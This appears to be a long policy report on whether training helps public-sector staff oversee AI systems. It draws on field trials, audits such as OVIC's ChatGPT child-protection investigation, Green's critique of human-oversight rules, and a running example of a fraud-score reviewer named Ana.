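A natural response to these failures is to train whole teams, so that people return to colleagues who have learned the same things. Many trainers doubt that this would be enough, and Canadian HR Reporter's *Can you change an organization's culture through training?* gives the prevailing view that changing an organisation's culture through training is almost impossible. A large trial in Ghana's civil service suggests that this view is too pessimistic, but also that training a whole team can work less well than training one of its members.

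Rasul, Rogger and Williams (2017), in *Training for Productivity*, built the trial into a two-week course that civil servants below the rank of director take every three to five years. Nearly everyone attends because the course is required for a promotion interview. About 700 people take it each year. Senior officials had criticised it as too abstract. Half of the participants were to get a new module of three two-hour sessions, in which they would diagnose a problem in their own division, write a work plan for solving it and role-play how their colleagues might react.

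The researchers also planned to select about 100 participants at random and invite their entire divisions to a one-day session on the same themes within three weeks. The average division has 11 members. Each division was to agree on a charter of reforms and rehearse putting it into practice. Because the researchers assigned the two kinds of training separately, they could estimate the effect of each.

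Azulai, Rasul and colleagues reported in *Can training improve organisational culture?* that culture and performance had improved 6 to 18 months after the training. The individual module accounted for the whole improvement, and the team session had no effect. Rogger's *Evidence-Based Training for Civil Servants* reports that the programme made participants more productive, improved how they processed government files and made teams more likely to finish their tasks. Few studies of training have measured such changes in an office's work.

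*Ideas Generation in Hierarchical Bureaucracies* (Fornasari, Rasul and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for the difference. Ghana's ministries have strong hierarchies in which junior staff feel unable to suggest new ideas. People who took the module individually became more likely to raise and discuss ideas, and their suggestions improved administrative processes. The divisions that trained together mostly ignored the advice to look for small, practical improvements. They instead proposed expensive reforms of the whole civil service, which no division could carry out.

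The explanation is plausible, since an official may hesitate to criticise a filing procedure in front of the person who designed it. But the trial did not test it directly, because the individual module and the team session differed in length, place and format as well as in who attended. A new trial, due to run until September 2027, may help. *Strengthening State Capacity Through Evidence-Based Performance Diagnostics* (Augsburg, 2025) describes a plan to give randomly chosen Ghanaian directorates a module on management. Afterwards, a manager will lead the team's assessment of its own performance in some directorates, and workers will lead it in others. If hierarchy was the problem, the teams led by workers should do better.

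For AI oversight, the result applies best to modest improvements that a division can make itself. The module encouraged suggestions like Ana's idea of adding a note about shared houses to the instructions. A proposal to suspend the fraud score is different because it would threaten a contract and perhaps a senior manager's reputation. The Ghanaian trial gives no reason to think that six hours of training would get it approved.

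### Team training in hospitals and cockpits

Medical researchers have tested team training against a harder outcome, harm to patients. In 2010 Julia Neily and colleagues published a study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* of 108 hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Surgical teams prepared for two months, then the hospitals closed their operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses could train together. They learned to challenge one another when they saw a risk, and to use checklists in briefings before operations and debriefings afterwards. Coaches followed up every quarter for a year.

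Deaths after surgery fell by 18 per cent in the 74 hospitals that had completed the training and by 7 per cent in the 34 that had not. Nobody assigned the hospitals at random, however, and the trained ones started with a higher death rate, 17 per 1,000 operations against 15. Both groups finished at 14. Hospitals with unusually bad results tend to improve even without training. When the researchers matched similar hospitals, they still found a larger decline in the trained group, so the training probably helped, though perhaps by less than the difference between 18 and 7 per cent.

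A randomised trial of teamwork training in maternity wards was less encouraging. Peter Nielsen and colleagues (2007) assigned 15 American hospitals to training or a comparison group and analysed more than 28,000 births. Harm to mothers and babies was about as common in both groups. Trained teams started emergency caesareans faster, 21 minutes after the decision compared with 33, but this was the only one of several measures of care that clearly differed, so the result may partly reflect chance. Fifteen hospitals may have been too few to detect a modest effect on harm.

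The surgical programme taught people new things, but it also added a routine. A briefing before every operation gives nurses a set time to speak. Because the programme combined training, checklists and coaching, the study cannot show which of them saved lives. Ana's office could copy the whole package by holding a ten-minute meeting each morning where reviewers discuss one score they rejected and one they nearly accepted.

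Airlines developed crew resource management training after investigators found that some crashes happened because junior crew members did not challenge a captain's mistake. Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of this training in 2001. Crews liked it, learned from it and generally worked together better afterwards, but the reviewers could not determine whether it had made flying safer. Crashes are too rare for most studies to detect a change in their frequency. An office whose AI system seldom causes serious harm faces the same difficulty, and will usually have to measure whether people speak up and whether anyone acts on what they say.

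### The case for changing the structure first

In a 2016 article for *Harvard Business Review*, Michael Beer of Harvard Business School, with Magnus Finnström and Derek Schrader, argued that most organisations make the mistake of training people before changing the jobs they return to. They called the money that companies waste on training "the great training robbery". In their view, roles, responsibilities and relationships shape how people behave at work more than knowledge does, so a person who learns a new behaviour and returns to an unchanged job will soon drop it.

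In their alternative, senior managers first agree on a direction. Staff then describe frankly and anonymously what stands in the way, and managers redesign roles and relationships in response. Coaching helps people grow into the new roles, and formal training follows only where someone still lacks a skill. Finally, the organisation measures the results and adjusts how it selects, assesses and promotes people.

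Beer and his co-authors cite research from the 1950s in which supervisors took a leadership course and mostly returned to their old habits, except for those whose own bosses practised what the course had taught. A 1990 study of six large companies by Beer and other colleagues found that change succeeded when managers began with the work itself and failed when headquarters began with company-wide programmes. This evidence comes from case studies and consulting rather than from trials comparing the two approaches, but the failure in Burkina Faso fits this pattern. *Hierarchy and Information* (Rogger and Somani, 2018), a study of Ethiopian officials' knowledge of the areas they served, fits it too. Briefings reduced the officials' errors by a quarter of a standard deviation, but their effect depended on the incentives in each organisation.

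The clearest counterexample is Ghana, where the work of the divisions improved after the individual module even though it gave nobody a new role, more money or a different boss. A course for Ghana's traffic police is a more tentative counterexample. Danila Serra and her co-authors studied the course, which encouraged officers to reflect on why they had joined and to see themselves as "Agents of Change". It involved no performance-based rewards or penalties, although the police later held an award ceremony. Data from some districts were consistent with a short-term change in how officers behaved on the road. The economics course for American judges and the econometrics course for Pakistani officials also seem to have changed decisions without changing anyone's job.

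A strict rule of changing structure before training people also has a logical difficulty, because somebody has to know what to change. Beer's own method begins with senior managers learning about obstacles from their staff, which is effectively a form of training. A manager who has never heard of automation bias is unlikely to ask whether reviewers should see the fraud score before or after they read the file.

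### When each order works

The structure should change before people are trained when the obstacle is already known and the learners cannot remove it. Ana can't stop the software from returning cleared claims, so from a course on spotting wrong scores she would mainly learn how many of her corrections disappear. A new policy should also come before training if it will determine which skills people need. Personnel managers in Burkina Faso would have gained more from a course held after the government had chosen its evaluation system.

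Waiting to train people until the system is about to arrive also gives them less time to forget what they learned. In 1998, Winfred Arthur and colleagues pooled studies of skill loss and found that performance fell by about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. An office that trains its reviewers in January for a system that arrives in spring of the next year will have to train many of them again.

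Training can come first when the learners have discretion and the changes they might make cost little. The Ghanaian officials could change how they handled files without a new budget. It also makes sense to start with training when no one yet knows what is wrong. A workshop on old cases can give the office something specific to fix, provided that participants feel safe enough to describe the problem and someone outside the workshop is willing to listen. Given how the team sessions in Ghana went, a manager might reasonably collect ideas from reviewers one at a time.

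When an organisation introduces a new system or rule on a fixed date, training and structural change must happen together. Bangladesh did this when it reformed public procurement. A central unit monitored how officials applied the new purchasing rules, used its findings to revise the course, and sent extra help to trainees who were struggling. This allowed mistakes in either the rules or the training to be found while there was still time to correct them.

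Ana's office could combine these approaches without much expense. It would first train her manager and two or three experienced reviewers, and have them work through old files to find out what stops people from correcting wrong scores. The manager would then ask the supplier to stop returning cleared claims, and set aside more time for the difficult ones. The other caseworkers would take the course in the week the new arrangements began, and practise on the screen they were about to use. If the supplier refused to change the software, the office would know before paying to train everyone else.

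## The gap between AI governance principles and daily practice

Many organisations set out their commitments in a document, such as a code of ethics, a list of AI principles or a chatbot policy, and expect staff to apply it in daily work. The document alone may change little. Software developers who read a well-known code of ethics answered ethical dilemmas much like developers who had not, and many public employees do not know whether their organisation has an AI policy. Training can help staff understand the rules, but they also need the authority, time and information to follow them.

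### An experiment with a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, publishes a code of ethics meant to guide ethical decisions in computing. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether reading the code changes what developers say they would do. The study used 11 short dilemmas, most based on questions programmers had posted in an online forum. In one, a developer can either take company code home on a personal hard drive or stay late at the office. Another resembles the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's diesel cars ran software that cheated emissions tests.

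The participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 professionals with at least five years' experience. They all imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it rested on the ACM code, and gave them a summary and a link to the full text. For each dilemma, participants chose one of two actions or said they were unsure.

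The code made no statistically significant difference to how either students or professionals answered any of the 11 dilemmas. Excluding two students who had hardly looked at the code did not change the result.

This is weaker evidence against codes of ethics than it may seem. The comparison group had also heard about strong ethical standards, so the experiment measured what the code adds to a general appeal to ethics. Some dilemmas left little room for improvement. In one, 59 of the 63 students chose to stay late rather than take source code home. The study could also have missed a moderate effect. In a dilemma about intellectual property, 71 per cent of the professionals who saw the code of ethics chose the first option, compared with 50 per cent of those who did not. With so many comparisons, a gap of that size could be chance, but it could also be real. Participants also stated only what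 they intended to do. In other fields, several earlier studies found that people who had seen a code of ethics made fewer unethical choices, while others found no effect.

McNamara and colleagues also noticed that 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when asked afterwards about news stories. None of the 19 had said they would write the test-evading software, while the other students were more willing to write it. A memorable case may therefore influence people more than a list of principles, which would fit the better results from lessons built on specific AI errors. But the study did not randomly assign students to learn about Volkswagen, and those who knew about it may already have cared more about such issues.

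Ethics teaching that is more active than reading a document can affect real choices. Sessions on AI fairness affected the choices of senior Pakistani bureaucrats, who controlled budgets.

### Missing records in the US government

The gap between rules and practice often first appears as missing paperwork. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (Brookings, 2026) reports that for more than 85 per cent of the high-impact AI uses they had in operation in 2025, US federal agencies left out some of the required information about how they were managing the risks. The figure comes from the inventories of AI uses that agencies must publish. In 2025, 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses and classed 445 as high-impact.

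For each high-impact use, agencies are supposed to report on four things: testing before launch, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring, and how people can appeal. A system counts towards the 85 per cent if any required item is missing, so the figure does not mean that 85 per cent had no safeguards. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an online register built from the agencies' own entries, lists only 16 systems with an appeal process. It marks blank fields as "not stated" because an agency may have a safeguard it did not report.

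A blank can have several causes. The agency may never have tested the system, or it may have tested it and kept no record. The office that filled in the form may not have known what to report. A contractor may have the test results, since contractors helped develop 72 per cent of the fully operational systems for which agencies gave details. Some agencies may not have finished putting the safeguards in place, because the White House memorandum of April 2025 gave them a year to do so.

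None of this shows that training failed, because Brookings did not compare offices with trained and untrained staff or find out whether the people responsible for these systems had taken a course. Training could help an official understand what an impact assessment is, but an official whose agency has no appeal process would still have none to report.

Audits by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, give more detail about the causes. At the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), GAO found that over a quarter of the entries in the agency's AI inventory did not explain how the system would benefit the agency. The inventory also left out several AI tools that IRS officials said contractors had supplied to help build criminal cases. Several bodies within the IRS oversaw individual systems, but none was responsible for managing AI investments across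 the agency. GAO recommended that the IRS check the quality of inventory entries, explain more clearly to its offices what they must report, and identify gaps in its staff's skills, but only the last of these is mainly a job for training.

The Small Business Administration published its first AI inventory in March 2026, although the government had been developing the requirement since 2020. Its officials told GAO that they could not determine why the agency had not published one earlier, and mentioned poor documentation and turnover among the staff responsible. If those staff had taken a course, the agency would have lost much of the benefit when they left, but it would still have had a written procedure if one had existed.

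Agencies also decide for themselves which systems are high-impact. Brookings found that two parts of the Department of Homeland Security treated similar situations differently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement classed systems as not high-impact if their output was not the "principal basis" for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection classed such systems as high-impact. An official at headquarters may believe that a score is only one factor in a decision when the caseworkers who use it every day follow it almost every time. Between 2024 and 2025, agencies removed 32 systems from the most sensitive category, including nine that the Department of Justice uses for law enforcement. The government had narrowed the definition, so many of these changes may be correct, but a system that loses the label no longer has to meet the requirements for testing and appeals.

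### Policies that staff have not heard of

A policy cannot guide people who do not know it exists. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, surveyed more than a thousand civil servants in 12 American states. Fifty-one per cent did not know whether their organisation had a policy on generative AI, and another 9 per cent said it had none.

Yet more than 70 per cent said they had received some formal training in using generative AI at work. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of all respondents had taken some training and still did not know whether a policy existed. Of those with training, 71 per cent called it effective, and it may well have been effective at teaching them to write prompts. But a general course from an outside provider does not usually cover the employer's own rules, and the employer may assume that it does.

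This part of the gap is easy to close. A manager can send staff a one-page policy and spend ten minutes going through it at a team meeting. But people who know the rule may still break it, especially if doing so saves them time.

### A court report written with ChatGPT

OVIC's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024) describes how a worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT for a court report. OVIC, the state's privacy regulator, investigated the case. The worker's department gave staff a good deal of general training but had almost no rules about AI.

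The report concerned a young child whose parents faced charges for sexual offences, though not against the child. It stated that the father had used a doll for sexual purposes. It later listed the same doll among the "age-appropriate toys" that showed how well the parents supported the child's development. The worker's team manager reviewed and approved the report. About a week after the worker submitted it, a lawyer for the department read it before a hearing and noticed its strange language and weak risk assessment. The department withdrew the report and submitted a new one. The mistakes did not affect the court's decision.

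The worker admitted using ChatGPT to save time and make documents look more professional, but denied entering personal information. OVIC concluded that the worker probably had entered names, partly because colleagues had seen the worker do so when demonstrating the tool. If the worker already knew that names should stay out of a public chatbot, another reminder might not have prevented the breach.

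The worker's team had known about the worker's use of ChatGPT for three or four months. The department reviewed 796 cases that the unit had handled in a year and found signs of possible ChatGPT use in 100 of them. The reviewers often could not tell whether a poor passage came from the chatbot or from a rushed caseworker, because the unit's risk assessments had other weaknesses too. Nearly 900 of the department's employees, or 13 per cent of its workforce, had visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. The chief information officer emailed them to ask how they used AI, and ten replied.

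At the time of the incident, the department had a policy on acceptable use of technology, a code of conduct, and online courses on privacy, security and human rights. It had also held three sessions for managers that mentioned the risks of generative AI, and expected them to discuss these risks with their teams. It had no specific rules on chatbots, gave front-line staff no AI training and did not block chatbot websites. The case therefore shows that general privacy training was not enough to prevent the incident, but not whether a good course on AI would have prevented it.

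The department's next steps improved the rules more than the training. In October 2023 it told staff not to enter client information into public AI tools or use them for child protection questions. It also held two lunchtime talks, which 550 and 500 people attended. In an annual report, the department could have presented these as 1,050 attendances at AI training, but the first talk was mostly about phishing, and its slides had one bullet point on the risks and limitations of AI.

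OVIC decided that the risks in child protection were too great for the department to manage through policy and guidance alone, particularly as it could not see what staff typed into the tools. In September 2024 it ordered six actions:

- Tell child protection staff not to use external AI text tools for their work.
- Block 15 named tools, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.
- Search regularly for similar new tools and block those too.
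- Prevent these staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software.
- Notify OVIC when each of these measures was in place.
- Report to OVIC every six months on how well they worked.

The department had to keep the blocks in place until 5 November 2026 unless it could show OVIC that better controls had made them unnecessary. None of the six actions was a training course.

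A block has an advantage over a course because it still works when staff are tired, busy or unconvinced. But it does not stop someone from using a personal phone, and OVIC's list left out AI features built into common search engines. It also prevents harmless uses along with dangerous ones. Most importantly, it does not improve the manager's check, which missed a plain contradiction within a single report. The lawyer caught the contradiction by knowing what a sound risk assessment looks like, which few AI courses teach. The manager may have known this too, but had less time or trusted the author more.

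### Green's case against human oversight rules

In Victoria a human check missed an error. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues more broadly that rules requiring such checks can themselves do harm. Green examined 41 laws, policies and other official documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green uses "human oversight" more narrowly than most, to mean a person's judgment about a single output, as when Ana reviews a fraud score.

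Green argues that agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes, which is harder than making the original prediction. In many studies Green cites, people followed wrong advice or overrode good advice. In several American jurisdictions, judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score.

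Green argues that requiring human oversight that doesn't work makes a bad system look safe. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The court had concerns about the tool's accuracy and fairness, but let judges consider its scores at sentencing as long as they used their own discretion and received a written list of warnings. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because a score that never changes a sentence is useless, and if scores do change sentences, the court should have asked whether they were good enough to do so. The list of warnings also resembles a very short AI literacy lesson, and such lessons have a poor record of helping people tell right outputs from wrong ones.

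Oversight rules can shift blame to the person with the least power. Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet according to Green, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The detective should have investigated properly, but senior officials had chosen to use the system.

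### Can better conditions answer the criticism?

Defenders of human oversight can argue that it fails mainly when overseers lack the skills or conditions to do it well. A competent reviewer with authority, time and the relevant information might do much better than a hurried one who sees only a score. EU law reflects this view by requiring that people who oversee high-risk AI systems have competence, training, authority and support.

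Green already addresses part of this reply. Most judges already have the authority to override an algorithm, and they often use it badly. Explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust wrong advice more. Training can weaken automation bias but not eliminate it, which is consistent with the Lahore doctors following wrong advice after a 20-hour course.

These findings show that no single condition is enough, but few studies have tested whether oversight works when all the conditions are met together. Green also cites a more encouraging case from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. An evaluation found that they overrode many of the score's errors. They could compare the score with the details of the call and other records, and they had the authority to disagree with it.

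The reply is weakest when the system should not exist. If a city has no good reason to score benefit claimants for fraud, perfect reviewers would correct inaccurate scores and make the scheme easier to defend. Ana's managers and elected representatives can decide whether the city should use such scores, but she cannot.

Green therefore wants to move the main check from the individual to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm for serious decisions, an agency would have to justify its use in writing and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. It could test the oversight first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use the algorithm. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments may not use without the city council's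 approval.

This proposal still requires training but changes who needs it most. Somebody at the agency has to design the test, and councillors have to understand that a system can be 95 per cent accurate and still be wrong in most of the cases it flags. The procedure could also become a formality. US agencies already have to provide information about tests and monitoring for high-impact systems, and Brookings found that they did not always provide all of it.

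### Authority, time and information

Knowledge is of limited use to a reviewer who has no time to apply it. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program picked out claims where the test did not match the diagnosis, and the doctors signed off the rejections in batches. Cigna replied that the program was simple sorting software rather than AI, meant to speed up payment for cheap, routine tests that patients had already had. The doctors had years of medical training, far more than any AI course could provide, but nobody can use that training to review a medical file in 1.2 seconds.

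The number of warnings also matters. In a 2017 study of 112 primary care clinicians in the United States, Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians became about 30 per cent less likely to accept a computer's reminder with each additional reminder during a patient's visit. They were also less likely to accept reminders when more of them were repeats. The study did not assign reminders at random, so sicker patients or harder visits may explain part of this. Even so, a manager who wants reviewers to take each flag seriously should be wary of sending more.

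For Ana's office, the problem is partly arithmetic. If a proper review takes 25 minutes instead of 12, she can do about 19 claims a day instead of forty, and the office would need more than two reviewers to do her present work. It might instead send her only claims with scores above 90, and accept that some frauds with lower scores will go through. Or it could divide her time unevenly:

10 difficult claims × 30 minutes + 30 simple claims × 6 minutes = 480 minutes

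The uneven plan needs no extra staff, but the office must know in advance which claims are difficult. Claims involving shared addresses would be a sensible place to start. The office would also have to re-examine a random sample of the "simple" claims.

A reviewer's authority depends on small procedures as well as job titles. Some agencies require staff to justify every override in writing and get a supervisor's approval. This can prevent careless or biased overrides, but it also gives reviewers the same reason Ana has to agree with the machine. An office can reduce that incentive by also asking for written reasons for a random sample of acceptances. The supervisor also has to be available, because Ana's authority is of little use if approval takes three days and the claimant's rent is due tomorrow.

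Reviewers also need to know how the work was produced. The Victorian manager would have been more likely to spot the problem if the worker had marked the passages ChatGPT wrote, but staff who fear punishment will not mark such passages.

Brookings found that federal employees had limited incentives to take the government's AI courses because of the other demands on their time. It recommends that agencies set aside working hours for training and reward it in annual performance reviews. Rewarding attendance may not improve oversight, however, so it would be better to reward reviewers who report faults that turn out to be real.

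### Courses for show and courses for use

Decoupling is the separation of an organisation's formal policies from what its staff do. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described it in 1977. In their account, organisations adopt the policies that regulators, funders and the public expect because they need those groups' approval. If a policy would interfere with daily work, managers leave the work as it is. They also avoid inspecting the work closely, since that might reveal the gap.

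Decoupling can happen without anyone lying. In Ana's office, a legal team might write a policy promising careful human review of every score, while an operations team sets a target of forty claims a day. Both teams may mean well and never compare the two documents. Ana has to reconcile the policy with the target, and her manager measures her work only against the target.

In 2012 Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell described a related problem, in which staff follow a policy but the policy does little to achieve its purpose. For example, everyone who oversees an AI system could attend a required hour of slides on the history of neural networks and learn little about how to oversee it.

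Decoupling is hard to recognise from outside, partly because an office that has only started to build its oversight looks much the same. The website APS AI Tracker, which follows Australian agencies' public statements about AI, gives an example on its page *Department of Social Services*. By February 2026 the department had made a course on AI fundamentals mandatory, but most of the government's other AI requirements were still "in development", with deadlines running to December. A course is one of the easiest requirements to complete, so it is often finished first. The department had also appointed a chief AI officer and published its deadlines, so outsiders can check later whether it met the other requirements.

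In October 2026, Australia's privacy regulator published a statement that combined mandatory AI ethics training with a governance board, a register of AI uses and named officials responsible for monitoring, according to APS AI Tracker's *Office of the Australian Information Commissioner*. This system gives staff somewhere to take a concern. But it is still only a statement, and the regulator published it with "XXXXX" in place of the date of its last update.

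An auditor can learn more from what happens around a course than from its syllabus.

| What to check | Signs of a course for show | Signs of a course that supports real duties |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Everyone takes the same course, and no one has a list of overseers | Each system has named overseers who train on it |
| Authority | Trained staff cannot correct or stop the system | Corrections take effect, and a named manager can suspend the system |
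| Time | Targets stay the same after the course | Managers reduce caseloads or set aside time for checking |
| Reports of faults | Nobody has to answer them | A named person replies and records what changed |
| Evidence | Certificates and attendance figures | Results on cases with known errors, and samples of real reviews |

No single sign proves that an institution bought training for appearances. An office may keep its old targets because they already allow enough time, and a small agency may not need separate courses. Staff may also fail to use what they learned for the ordinary reasons that World Bank evaluators found, such as irrelevant content or a lack of resources.

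An auditor could check this more directly by choosing at random a claim that Ana cleared last month despite a high score, then finding out whether the claimant was paid, whether the software flagged the claim again, and who read Ana's note about the shared address. If the office has no such claims, the auditor should ask whether the system made no mistakes, Ana missed them, or she had learned that clearing a claim was not worth the trouble.
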